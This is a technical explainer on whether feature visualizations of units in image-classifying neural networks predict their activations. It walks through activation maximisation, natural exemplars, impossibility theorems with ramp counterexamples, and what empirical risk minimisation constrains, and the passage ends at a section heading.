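# Does training make feature visualizations of neural network units informative?

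## What a feature visualization is and what it is asked to predict

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. These networks pass an image through a series of layers, each made of many small computing units, and the last layer outputs an answer, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. A feature visualization is a synthetic image made by an optimisation procedure that raises the output of one chosen unit as high as it can. People look at the image and try to work out what the unit detects. The technique dates from 2009 and is among the best-known tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal parts.

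Such an element is usually called a unit. It may be a single neuron or a channel of a convolutional layer. A channel applies one small grid of weights at every position of the image, producing a map of results that can be averaged into a single number. Either way, a unit is a function f that takes an image x and returns a number f(x), its activation. Training sets the weights, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a given unit responds to.

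An image with a very high f(x) is an obvious place to start studying f, but it is much less clear how much we can learn from it about f on all the other images. Most of the dispute about the method is over this question.

### Building the image

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the procedure under the name activation maximisation. They looked for the image with the highest activation among all images of a fixed norm (roughly, a fixed total intensity):

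x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Without some such limit, the procedure could raise the activation of many units just by making the pixels more extreme. The weights of the network stay frozen throughout and only the pixels change. In its present form the algorithm usually runs like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Shift, rotate or rescale the image a little, at random.
3. Pass it through the network, read off f(x), and compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast f(x) would rise or fall if that pixel got slightly brighter.
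4. Move all the pixels a small step: x ← x + ε₁ ∂f/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x. The first term raises the activation. The second lowers R(x), a penalty on unnatural-looking images (the regulariser), and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when the activation has levelled off or passed a threshold, or after a set number of steps.

The loop closely resembles training, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). It adjusts the image while holding the weights fixed, which is the reverse of training.

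The 2009 version had no random transformations or penalty and only rescaled the image after each step to the average norm of the images in the dataset. On networks trained on photographs, this procedure tends to produce fine-grained static that activates the unit very strongly but looks like nothing to a person. Random shifts help because a pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its effect when the image moves, so only patterns that tolerate the shifts keep growing. A common choice for the penalty R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses static but also sharp edges.

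Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave a recipe that researchers still use. They ran 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step they jittered the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and jittered it again by up to 8 pixels. They also stored the image as a set of frequencies instead of pixels, which seems to reduce the static further. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran much the same loop for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches. The target can also be something other than a neuron. In *Probing the Probes* (2025) it is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a concept such as "car" or "horse". In *SALVE*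 (2025) it is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, few of which are active at once.

So the picture depends on the starting noise, the transformations and the penalty as well as on f. The stronger the natural-image prior, the harder it is to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit. Gradient ascent is also not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because it climbs to a local peak, and a unit deep in a network may have many.

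### Natural exemplars

A simpler way to get images with high activations is to run a whole dataset through the network, sort the images by f(x), and keep the top few (nine is common). These natural exemplars are the usual alternative to synthetic visualizations.

Erhan and colleagues first considered the dataset images that most activate a unit, but saw three problems: how many to keep, how to combine them, and how to tell which part of each image is responsible for the activation. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a photograph of a bird on a branch. If the activation is high, one cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch caused it. The most informative image may also be missing from the dataset, and the top nine images may all be of one kind even though several kinds activate the unit.

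Exemplars are real inputs, so they cannot be artefacts of optimisation. Olah and colleagues also credited them with a big advantage in variety, because one can look through images across the whole range of activations, whereas optimisation generally gives one extreme case. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, still describe a trade-off between retrieval, which a finite dataset limits, and optimisation, which can produce images unlike anything natural. They add that when a unit rarely reaches high activations, most of the exemplars above any cut-off lie only just above it, so a slight change of cut-off can swap many of them for others. They derive this effect mathematically and find it in a two-dimensional toy model.

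### Early claims, and an early warning

Erhan and colleagues originally claimed only that a pattern to which a unit responds maximally "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing." Their evidence came from small networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they started the optimisation from nine random images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a third-layer unit is a highly irregular function of its input. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own unit. On 20×20 patches, different starts no longer led to roughly the same pattern. They thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect simple pictures for units in networks that take larger images as input, though they had some hope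 for convolutional networks.

This is decent evidence that those units had one dominant peak, but it doesn't show much about the rest of the function, because a function with a single peak can fall from it in almost any way.

Olah and colleagues made the stronger claim that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." In the case of the bird, nothing pushes the optimiser to draw a branch unless a branch raises the activation. In one of their examples, the plain visualization of a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had eyes and downward-curving edges, so one might guess that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once with an extra term that pushed the images to differ. Some of the results had no eyes, so fur texture became the better guess. Images from the dataset were broadly consistent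 with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

The example is evidence both for and against the method, since the single picture on its own suggested the wrong prediction and more pictures were needed to correct it. It also covers only one unit, which the authors picked as an illustration and checked by eye. They showed another unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and wrote that the method by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

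Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that pictures of what most activates a neuron encourage three assumptions that may be false: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for some distinct part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's. They illustrated the problem with the first assumption using an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise and its activation follows the image's probability under a bell-curve distribution. The most probable image is the average one, a flat grey square, yet practically every sample of noise looks like television static. An optimiser would be correct to return the grey square, but a person who saw it would badly misunderstand the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos criticised researchers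 for not always testing whether their visualizations were representative.

### Two functions that fit the same data

One picture might tell us more about a unit in a trained network than it does about the neuron in that example, because trained units may be different. We need three terms to describe what training might contribute.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss measures how wrong the function's output is on one example. The usual way to look for such a function is gradient descent, which starts from some weights, computes how the average loss would change with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, which takes much less computation. Inductive bias is whatever makes the procedure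 favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

Take an image of just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The training set holds one image, with both pixels at 1, and the correct output for it is 2. Consider two candidates:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂  and  g(x) = 2x₁

Both fit perfectly, so ERM does not determine which one is chosen. On a new image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, f gives 1 and g gives 2. Suppose we train a model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by gradient descent, starting with both weights at zero. The two pixels are equal in the only training image, so both weights get the same update at every step, and training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1, which is f. If the weights start at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0, which is g, they stay there because the loss is already zero. Here the choice between f and g depends entirely on the starting point and the update rule.

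Suppose a visualization of the trained unit shows both pixels at 1, with activation 2. This image maximises both f and g, so it does not distinguish them. A person who knows that the weights started at zero can still choose f and predict the new activation correctly. The hope is that feature visualization works similarly in real networks. Many functions are consistent with the picture, but training may make most of them so unlikely that the picture is enough in practice. This two-pixel example does not show whether gradient descent has a similarly useful bias in a network with millions of weights.

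### Better than what?

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) argues that if visualizations give people causal insight, people should be able to predict how covering a patch of an image, such as a dog's head, changes a unit's activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) defines understanding a function f from a visualization as being able to say something about f(x) for a new image x. It calls any rule that turns the visualization into such predictions a decoder, whether the rule is a person's judgement or a computer program. The paper proves that no decoder comes with a guarantee, even for networks trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM). But a guarantee has to hold for every function in a class, and ordinary training may hardly ever produce the functions for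 which decoders fail.

The remaining question is about the average case. For units that ordinary training tends to produce, does giving a decoder a unit's visualization make its predictions of that unit's activations on new images more accurate than they would otherwise be? "Otherwise" can mean three things.

The weakest comparison is between the visualization and no explanation at all. Even without a visualization, people can do better than chance, because they still have the new image and some general expectations about networks. They did so in the patch-covering task of Zimmermann and colleagues.

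The second reading compares the visualization with natural exemplars. It matters most to anyone choosing a tool, and it can easily lead to a different answer from the first. In the same task, the synthetic images helped people on average but had no substantial advantage over images from the dataset.

The third reading compares the trained network with a copy that has the same architecture but random weights. It measures how much the visualization improves predictions in each network, then compares the two gains. Only this reading isolates the contribution of training, and its answer can be no even when the visualization is perfectly informative under the first reading. In the first layer, before any nonlinearity, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and as Erhan and colleagues noted, the image of fixed norm that maximises it is proportional to the weights.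 Multiplying that image pixel by pixel with each new image and summing the results therefore ranks new images exactly as the unit does, whether or not the network has been trained. Deeper in the network, a visualization might improve predictions much more for a trained unit than for its random counterpart, yet still help less than nine photographs.

Saliency maps show why the untrained control is worth running. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, and they looked convincing for years. Leavitt and Morcos recount how Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018 replaced the trained weights with random ones and found that many of the methods produced nearly the same maps as before. A Stanford web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, made an early, informal comparison of this kind for feature visualization. It compares units from a pretrained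 network with randomised ones and calls the pretrained ones more meaningful. That judgment rests on how the pictures look, which doesn't establish that they are useful for predicting f(x).

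## Why a unit's extremes do not determine its other activations

A function's peak constrains its values elsewhere very little. Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into eight theorems about what a decoder can and cannot guarantee. Most of the proofs need only straight lines. Some of the published statements are looser than they look, and checking them strengthens the case against a guarantee in some places and weakens it in others.

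### The prediction problem

An image here is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and activations also lie between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues represent the visualization of f by four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations themselves. A decoder D receives the four items and returns a prediction for every possible image. The theory places no limit on how D works or on how much computing power it uses. The error of D is its largest mistake on any image:

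‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ = the largest value of |f(x) − prediction for x| over all images x

This standard is demanding because a decoder that is accurate on every photograph but badly wrong on one image of static has a large error.

Geirhos and colleagues consider three levels of precision in predicting f(x). The strictest is to predict its exact value, the next is to predict it within some tolerance ε, and the least strict is to tell whether it is nearer to f_max or to f_min, which means telling whether it lies above or below the midpoint m = (f_max + f_min)/2. They argue that if people cannot make even the least strict prediction from a visualization, they have not gained a meaningful understanding of f from it.

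The range of the unit's activations is R = f_max − f_min. By Proposition 1, a decoder that predicts the midpoint m for every image has an error of at most R/2, because no activation is further than R/2 from m. This decoder uses only f_min and f_max and ignores both pictures. The pictures therefore improve the guarantee only if some decoder has a guaranteed error below R/2.

Theorem 1 rules this out for several classes of function, including the class of all functions, neural networks, piecewise affine functions and monotonic functions. For every decoder D and every f in the class, the class also contains a function f′ that has the same visualization as f but on which D has an error of at least R/2. Theorem 2 gives a similar result for the least demanding grade. Unless f is constant, there is an f′ with the same visualization for which D puts at least one image on the wrong side of the midpoint.

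The theorems do not imply that D fails on f itself, and no theorem could, because one can always design a decoder that returns f whenever it receives Φ(f). Such a decoder is perfect on f but fails on some other function that shares f's visualization. People can therefore predict particular units well without contradicting the theorems, but the visualization alone does not assure them that a given unit is one of those.

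### Two ramps

The proof requires two functions, f₁ and f₂, that have the same visualization but differ greatly on at least one image. A decoder receives the same four items for both, so it makes the same prediction. At the image where the functions differ most, the prediction's distances from f₁ and f₂ add up to at least the gap between the two functions, so at least one of those distances is half the gap or more.

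A one-pixel image illustrates how to find such a pair. Suppose the unit's activation is 0 at x_min = 0.2 and 1 at x_max = 0.8.

- f₁ is 0 up to x = 0.5, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.8, and stays at 1.
- f₂ is 0 up to x = 0.2, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, and stays at 1.

Both functions are 0 at x = 0.2 and 1 at x = 0.8, and neither goes below 0 or above 1. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. A decoder that predicts 0.5 there is off by 0.5 on both functions. If it predicts 0.9, it is off by 0.1 on f₂ but by 0.9 on f₁. Any prediction is off by at least 0.5 on at least one function, which is Theorem 1. Theorem 2 also follows, because f₁(0.5) is below the midpoint and f₂(0.5) is above it.

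The same construction works for other extremes, with the bend halfway between x_min and x_max and the heights stretched to f_min and f_max. If x_max lies to the left of x_min, the mirror images work. For an image with many pixels, both functions can depend on a single pixel, which can be any pixel where x_min and x_max differ.

The ramps never fall as x increases and consist of three straight pieces, so they settle the monotonic and piecewise affine classes at once. They are also neural networks. The usual building block of such networks is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a recipe for any one-dimensional function made of joined straight pieces: begin with the first piece and, at each bend, add a ReLU weighted by the change in slope. For the two ramps this gives

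f₁(x) = (10/3) · [ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.8)]

f₂(x) = (10/3) · [ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.5)]

The counterexamples can be about the smallest networks that exist, with only two ReLUs each. This is in line with a result in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) that a piecewise linear function of one variable with p pieces needs only p − 1 ReLUs if one of its end pieces is flat. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) states that, for inputs of any dimension, some ReLU network can exactly reproduce any given continuous piecewise linear function.

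### How much of the input space is affected

The two ramps are far apart only near 0.5. If x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, their mean absolute difference is 0.3 (two triangles of area 0.15). By the same halving argument, a decoder's mean error is only guaranteed to be at least 0.15 on one of them. A decoder that predicts the average of the two ramps has a mean error of 0.15 on both. The ramps lie on opposite sides of the midpoint only when x is between 0.35 and 0.65, so a decoder can put as few as 15% of inputs on the wrong side for each ramp. This matters for Theorem 2 because its published inequality uses an average-type norm (L₂), while its proof concerns only the worst input.

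A function on a cube can be a thin spike, with a maximum of 1 and an average as close to 0 as one likes. Geirhos and colleagues write that they could prove the same results for averages, with different constants, because the various norms are equivalent in finite-dimensional spaces. That equivalence holds for lists of numbers but not for functions on a cube, which form an infinite-dimensional space.

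In a different pair of functions, h₁ is 0 everywhere except for a triangular spike that reaches 1 at x = 0.8 and has a base 0.1 wide, and h₂ is 1 everywhere except for a notch of the same shape that reaches 0 at x = 0.2. Their extremes fit the same visualization as before, and their mean absolute difference is 0.9, so every decoder has a mean error of at least 0.45 on one of the two. Few people care about a unit's response to uniformly random inputs, which are static, but the pair also works for any other way of sampling images, including photographs, as long as the samples rarely fall close to x_min or x_max.

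The result therefore depends on being able to choose the unit freely, but it does not really depend on judging a decoder by one unusual input. It also depends on the class of functions allowed. Spikes and notches are not monotonic, and an increasing function with these extremes must be 0 to the left of 0.2 and 1 to the right of 0.8, so the average-error bound for monotonic functions in this example cannot exceed 0.3.

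### Stronger assumptions about the unit

A decoder might do better if it knew more about f in advance. The table below lists the assumptions about f that Geirhos and colleagues considered. The second column gives the error that, according to the published theorems, no decoder can guarantee to beat.

| What the decoder knows about f | Unbeatable error | Can it always tell which extreme f(x) is nearer to? | Theorems |
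|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R/2 | No | 1, 2 |
| f is a neural network | R/2 | No | 1, 2 |
| f is a network trained by ERM | R/2 | No | 1, 2 |
| f is L-Lipschitz, with L known | R/2 if L is large enough | Only for small L | 4, 5 |
| f is piecewise affine | R/2 | No | 1, 2 |
| f is monotonic | R/2 | No | 1, 2 |
| f is convex | R/4 | No | 3, 2 |
| f is affine, several inputs | R/2 in the worst case | No | 6, 7 |
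| f is affine, one input | 0 | Yes | 8 |
| f is constant | 0 | Yes | 8 |

The ERM row rests on the same ramps together with a convenient choice of training data.

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. This strong restriction excludes both ramps, because each climbs and then levels off. If the activation is 0 at x_min = 0 and 1 at x_max = 1, the proof of Theorem 3 compares the straight line f(x) = x with a function that stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The two differ by 0.5 at the bend, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.25, a quarter of the range, for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore left open the possibility that convexity halves the unavoidable error.

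Convexity alone barely reduces a decoder's worst-case error. If the bend moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the second function is still convex and has the same extremes, but the two functions differ by 0.9 at the bend, so any decoder must be off by at least 0.45 there for one of them. Moving the bend closer to 1 brings this bound arbitrarily close to half the range.

The Lipschitz assumption does help, if it is tight. A function is L-Lipschitz if changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. (For images, the distance is the largest change in any pixel.) The ramps have slope 2R divided by the distance between x_min and x_max, so they belong to the class whenever

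2R ≤ L · |x_max − x_min|

and the bound of R/2 then applies in full. In the running example this means L of at least 10/3. At the other end, L has to be at least 5/3, or no function could climb from 0 to 1 between 0.2 and 0.8. Only the values in between leave room for improvement.

It is easy to calculate how much f can still vary. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of how well functions can be reconstructed from limited data, describes the best decoder for Lipschitz functions. Each known value confines f to a cone that widens with distance from the known point. Together, the cones determine the highest and lowest possible functions, and the best prediction is halfway between them. In the running example, with L = 2 and both functions cut off at 0 and 1, the gap between them is 0.2 across most of the middle and grows to 0.4 at the edges. The best decoder's error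 is half the largest gap, so it is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

This example also reveals an error in the published result. When L is too small for the ramps, Theorem 4 gives a second lower bound, which is 0.4 here, but the best decoder has an error of 0.2. The proof omits the factor of one half from the halving argument, and restoring it lowers the bound to 0.2. In other cases, the uncorrected bound even exceeds the R/2 that Proposition 1 guarantees.

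The table's "only for small L" also needs qualifying, because even a small L can leave some inputs undecided. With L = 2, the highest and lowest possible functions lie on opposite sides of the midpoint for inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, so a decoder still cannot tell which side f is on for those inputs. A smaller L narrows this band, which disappears only at L = 5/3, where f has to be a straight line between its two extremes. A good Lipschitz bound therefore leaves few undecided inputs in this example, which may be enough in practice.

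### Affine units, where one might expect success

An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With a single input, its graph is a straight line, and the visualization gives two points on that line, so the decoder can recover f exactly. With two or more inputs, two points no longer determine f.

The function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, where each pixel lies between 0 and 1, is largest when each pixel with a positive weight is 1 and each pixel with a negative weight is 0. It is smallest when these values are swapped. So x_max gives only the signs of the weights, and R gives only the sum of their absolute values. The visualization doesn't show how that sum is divided between the pixels.

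The proof of Theorem 6 uses the case x_min = (0, 1) and x_max = (1, 0), with activations 0 and 1. Two functions that fit are x₁, which ignores the second pixel, and 1 − x₂, which ignores the first. On the image (1, 1) they give 1 and 0, so any prediction is again wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

The same proof treats f as fully recoverable whenever one extreme is at (0, 0), which is wrong if the other is at (1, 1). The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but on the image (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. The earlier choice between x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ was the same kind of problem. Theorem 6 still holds, since it claims no error in these cases, but it understates the problem. If both weights are nonzero, the two extremes are always at opposite corners, and the visualization never determines the weights.

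### Ties and flat stretches

The claim that f₁ and f₂ have the same visualization assumes that the visualization method returns the same maximum for both. Each function has many maxima, since f₁ equals 1 everywhere from 0.8 to 1 and f₂ equals 1 everywhere from 0.5 to 1. If the method always returned the leftmost maximum, it would return 0.8 for f₁ and 0.5 for f₂, and a decoder could tell them apart. Gradient ascent behaves a little like this. Started at 0.3, it climbs f₂ and stops around 0.5, where the slope ends, but it never moves on f₁ because the slope at 0.3 is zero.

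A slight tilt removes the ties. Replace the ramps with the functions obtained by joining these points with straight lines:

| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted f₁ | 0.002 | 0 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Tilted f₂ | 0.002 | 0 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.998 |

Each function now has one minimum, at 0.2, and one maximum, at 0.8. A careful search that starts at 0.3 and runs for long enough ends at 0.8 on both. The functions differ by 0.994 at x = 0.5, so an error of at least 0.497 on one of them is unavoidable. A gentler tilt brings this minimum error closer to 0.5, but never to 0.5 exactly. The theorem is therefore not meaningfully weaker for piecewise affine functions and ReLU networks.

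With many pixels the ties are far more extensive, because each ramp ignores every pixel but one. The cure is similar. Let a and b be the distances from x to x_min and to x_max, choose a small number δ, and replace each ramp f with

min(1 − δb, max(δa, f))

The modified function stays within δ of the original, remains piecewise affine, and has a single minimum and a single maximum in the required places.

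This repair does not work for monotonic functions, because an increasing function with its minimum at 0.2 must be flat to the left of 0.2, which makes ties unavoidable. If an increasing unit has only one minimum and one maximum, they must be the all-black image and the all-white image. Tilted ramps between those two points still give a bound close to R/2. The failure is clearer than before, because every such unit has the same visualization, however it responds to everything in between.

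### What a real search adds

Geirhos and colleagues assume the decoder has the exact global extremes, whereas researchers may have only a local peak. This assumption favors feature visualization, because a decoder that cannot succeed with the true extremes will not succeed with approximations of them.

But the image produced by a real search also depends on the slopes along the search path and on any penalty applied during the search. Some of this extra dependence could be useful, and for affine units it certainly is. Geirhos and colleagues concede in a remark that their negative results for affine functions rely on pixel values reaching their limits, and that a regularised search could make such functions predictable.

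To see why, suppose the search maximises f(x) minus a penalty of (λ/2)‖x − ½‖², where ½ stands for a uniform grey image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For an affine f with weights w, the slope of the whole expression is w − λ(x − ½), which vanishes at

x* = ½ + w/λ

Each pixel's brightness now encodes its weight, as long as λ is large enough to keep x* within the permitted pixel values. With λ = 8, the unit x₁ + x₂ gives the image (0.625, 0.625), and 2x₁ gives (0.75, 0.5). The less extreme image is more informative because a decoder who knows λ can read off both weights, then work out any constant term from the activation at x*.

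This works because an affine function has the same slope everywhere. For a curved function, the same calculation recovers only the slope of f at x*, and the slope at one unusual image may poorly predict the unit's activations on photographs. The remark therefore leaves a gap between the theorem and practice, but the gap is narrow unless the unit is close to affine over the images that matter.

### More images do not close the gap

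Practitioners often also look at several diverse maxima or at natural exemplars. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to both, because two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently, even close to those maxima.

Suppose two units have the same top nine natural exemplars out of a million images, with the same activations, all between 0.9 and 1. One unit might have an activation of 0 on every other image, and the other an activation of 0.89. Any prediction for a tenth image based only on these exemplars would be wrong by at least 0.445 for one of the two units. Looking at images from across the whole range of activations, as Olah and colleagues suggested, would distinguish these two units, but many other pairs would remain indistinguishable.

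Krieg and Ullrich's survey gives an idea of how many images one would need. They consider functions on the d-dimensional cube that are Lipschitz with L = 1, and let the investigator choose freely where to measure them. For any ε below 1/8, guaranteeing an average error of at most ε over the cube takes at least (1/(8ε))^d measurements. With ε = 1/16 this is 2^d, or 2^150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The proof uses the same idea as the ramps. Krieg and Ullrich take a function, which they call a fooling function, that is zero at every measured point and grows with distance from the nearest one. Its negative has the same measurements, so any decoder must give the same output for both.

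Smoother functions are not much easier to approximate. Krieg and Ullrich report that for infinitely smooth functions whose values and partial derivatives of every order never exceed 1 in size, guaranteeing a worst-input error below 1 takes at least 2^(d/2) measurements (with d/2 rounded down). Predicting 0 everywhere, without any measurements, already guarantees an error of at most 1. The survey finds that assumptions about a function's structure often suit the task better than ordinary smoothness does.

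Krieg and Ullrich use the class of functions to represent what one knows about f before measuring it. The worst-case error over the class is the best bound that this knowledge can guarantee. A narrower class can have a much better bound, as the Lipschitz example showed. Knowing that a unit was trained can improve the guarantee only if that knowledge excludes enough of the functions that share the unit's visualization.

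## What empirical risk minimisation rules out

The impossibility theorems formalise the assumption that a unit came from empirical risk minimisation in a way that excludes no network function. The assumption seems as though it should narrow the possibilities, because training selects for low loss and most functions would do badly on any real dataset.

### The definition

Geirhos and colleagues place a function f in the ERM class if f is a neural network and there is some probability distribution π over images X and labels Y (numbers between 0 and 1) for which

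f = arg min E[ℓ(f′(X), Y)], taken over all functions f′

Here ℓ is a Bregman loss, and E is the average over pairs drawn from π, not over a training set as the name of the class suggests. The minimum is over every function from images to [0, 1], whether or not a network can compute it.

A Bregman loss comes from a strictly convex function G, one whose graph is shaped like a bowl. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) gives the standard formula. For a prediction p and a label y that are single numbers, it is

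ℓ(p, y) = G(y) − G(p) − G′(p)(y − p)

Geometrically, the loss is how far G lies above its tangent at the prediction p, measured at the label y. It is zero when p = y and positive otherwise. With G(t) = t², the loss is the squared error, (y − p)². With G(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) and labels of 0 or 1, it is the logarithmic loss, which is standard for training yes-or-no classifiers.

All these losses have the same best prediction. Suppose the labels of a given image have mean μ. Predicting p instead of μ raises the average loss by

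E[ℓ(p, Y)] − E[ℓ(μ, Y)] = G(μ) − G(p) − G′(p)(μ − p) = ℓ(p, μ)

which is positive unless p = μ. If the label is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, the average squared error is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1. The absolute error |y − p| is not a Bregman loss, and its best prediction in this case is 1. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005), by Banerjee, Guo and Wang, proves that the conditional mean is the best prediction for every Bregman loss and, under mild conditions, that no other losses have this property.

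### Every network function is a minimiser

Take any network function f with values between 0 and 1, and build a distribution for it:

1. Draw an image x uniformly from all possible images.
2. Label it 1 with probability f(x), and 0 otherwise.

The mean label of x is then f(x). Because the minimum is over all functions, the prediction for one image doesn't constrain the prediction for another, so the expected loss is lowest when the prediction for each image is its mean label. The function f makes these predictions, so it belongs to the ERM class.

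Geirhos and colleagues use this recipe for the two ramp functions in their proof, but neither step depends on the shape of a ramp. The ERM class is therefore the same as the class of all network functions, so the table has identical rows for trained networks and networks in general. This conclusion and the analysis of fixed data below are reasoned from the definition and are not published theorems. The coin flips aren't necessary, since the definition allows labels between 0 and 1 and one could label each image with f(x).

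The problem is that the definition requires only "some" dataset, which could be one that nobody would ever collect. The recipe starts from the function we want and works backwards to data that would produce it. The theorem therefore covers every function that training could produce on some dataset, which is a much broader set than the functions that training produces on a given dataset. The two ramps even need contradictory data. At x = 0.5, every label is 0 for one ramp and 1 for the other, so anyone with a few labelled examples from near that point could tell the ramps apart without a visualization.

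### Holding the data fixed

Researchers usually know what data a network was trained on, so it would be more useful to assume that f minimises the expected loss for one particular π. What this assumption rules out depends on which images π covers.

Suppose first that π gives some probability to every region of the space of images. Then the only continuous function that minimises the loss is the one that returns the mean label of each image. A decoder given π can return that function and make no errors, so Theorem 1 fails for this class. But the decoder can do this without the visualization, so the visualization doesn't improve its predictions.

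There are two fairly modest ways around this conclusion. First, a person might know the data but not which output they are looking at. If a classifier has a thousand outputs and the visualization of one shows feathers, the picture helps them identify which of the thousand known functions it is, although the class name would help just as much. Second, people have limited computing power, unlike the decoders in the theory. Someone with a million labelled photographs cannot work out the mean label of a new image in their head, and a visualization might save them some of the effort.

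Now suppose that π covers only natural images. The expected loss then does not depend at all on what f does elsewhere. To see how much freedom this leaves, take images of one pixel, and suppose that natural images have values of x between 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean label equal to x. Join the points in each row with straight lines:

| x | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
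| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both functions minimise the loss and agree on every natural image, but A has its maximum at the white pixel and B at the black one. A person who saw B's visualization would probably guess that darker images activate B more strongly, when across all natural images it is lighter ones that do.

The impossibility result still holds for unnatural images. For any minimiser f and any unnatural image z that is not one of its two extremes, adding a narrow spike at z can raise f(z) almost to f_max, and adding a narrow notch can lower it almost to f_min. Both altered functions have the same loss and visualization as f, so any decoder is wrong about the value at z by nearly half the range for at least one of them. No such pair exists for natural images, because all continuous minimisers agree on them.

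So anyone who knows π perfectly already knows an output unit's activations on natural images. For someone who does not know π, ERM gives no guarantee that those activations are related to a maximum outside the natural images. Natural exemplars are more closely tied to what ERM optimises, because they are among the images that the loss constrains.

Synthetic maxima usually lie outside the region that the data cover. Geirhos and colleagues consider it plausible that visualizations and natural images do not overlap at all. In the example they show, the optimisation starts from noise and never produces anything that resembles a natural image. They also observe that visualizations usually activate units substantially more than natural images do, as one would expect if the search left that region.

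Machine learning researchers call the general problem underspecification, as in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The method adds constraints to produce these differences, so it shows that gradient-based training can reach such solutions, but not how often ordinary training runs reach different ones. Geirhos and colleagues changed a network's visualizations while barely affecting its accuracy, so low risk alone does not rule out a mismatch between a network's visualizations and its performance.

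### The training set is finite

Real training has no access to π, so it minimises the average loss over n examples. This amounts to replacing π with a distribution that assigns probability 1/n to each example and zero to everything else. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of ERM, and *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) notes that the data constrain the learned function only at the training points.

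The training set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,281,167 images. Taken literally, ERM constrains a classifier only on these images, not on any other photograph. Vicinal risk minimisation enlarges the constrained region by spreading each training example over its surroundings, but there is no obvious reason why that region should include the synthetic image that maximises a unit's activation.

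Yet trained networks classify new photographs quite well, so something other than ERM must be shaping their behaviour between the training points. This is probably the best reason to hope that visualizations are informative in practice. If training reliably selects functions that behave well between photographs, it may also select functions whose maxima, though far from any photograph, still have something to do with photographs. Good accuracy on new photographs doesn't establish this, though, because it is evidence only about how the networks behave on photographs.

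The definition omits whatever does this shaping. It assumes the minimum is reached, so it does not include the initial weights or the path of the optimiser. It also does not include the size of the network, because the minimum is over all functions. A small network that cannot represent the mean label everywhere can only approximate it, and the approximation depends on the network's architecture.

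### Hidden units have no loss of their own

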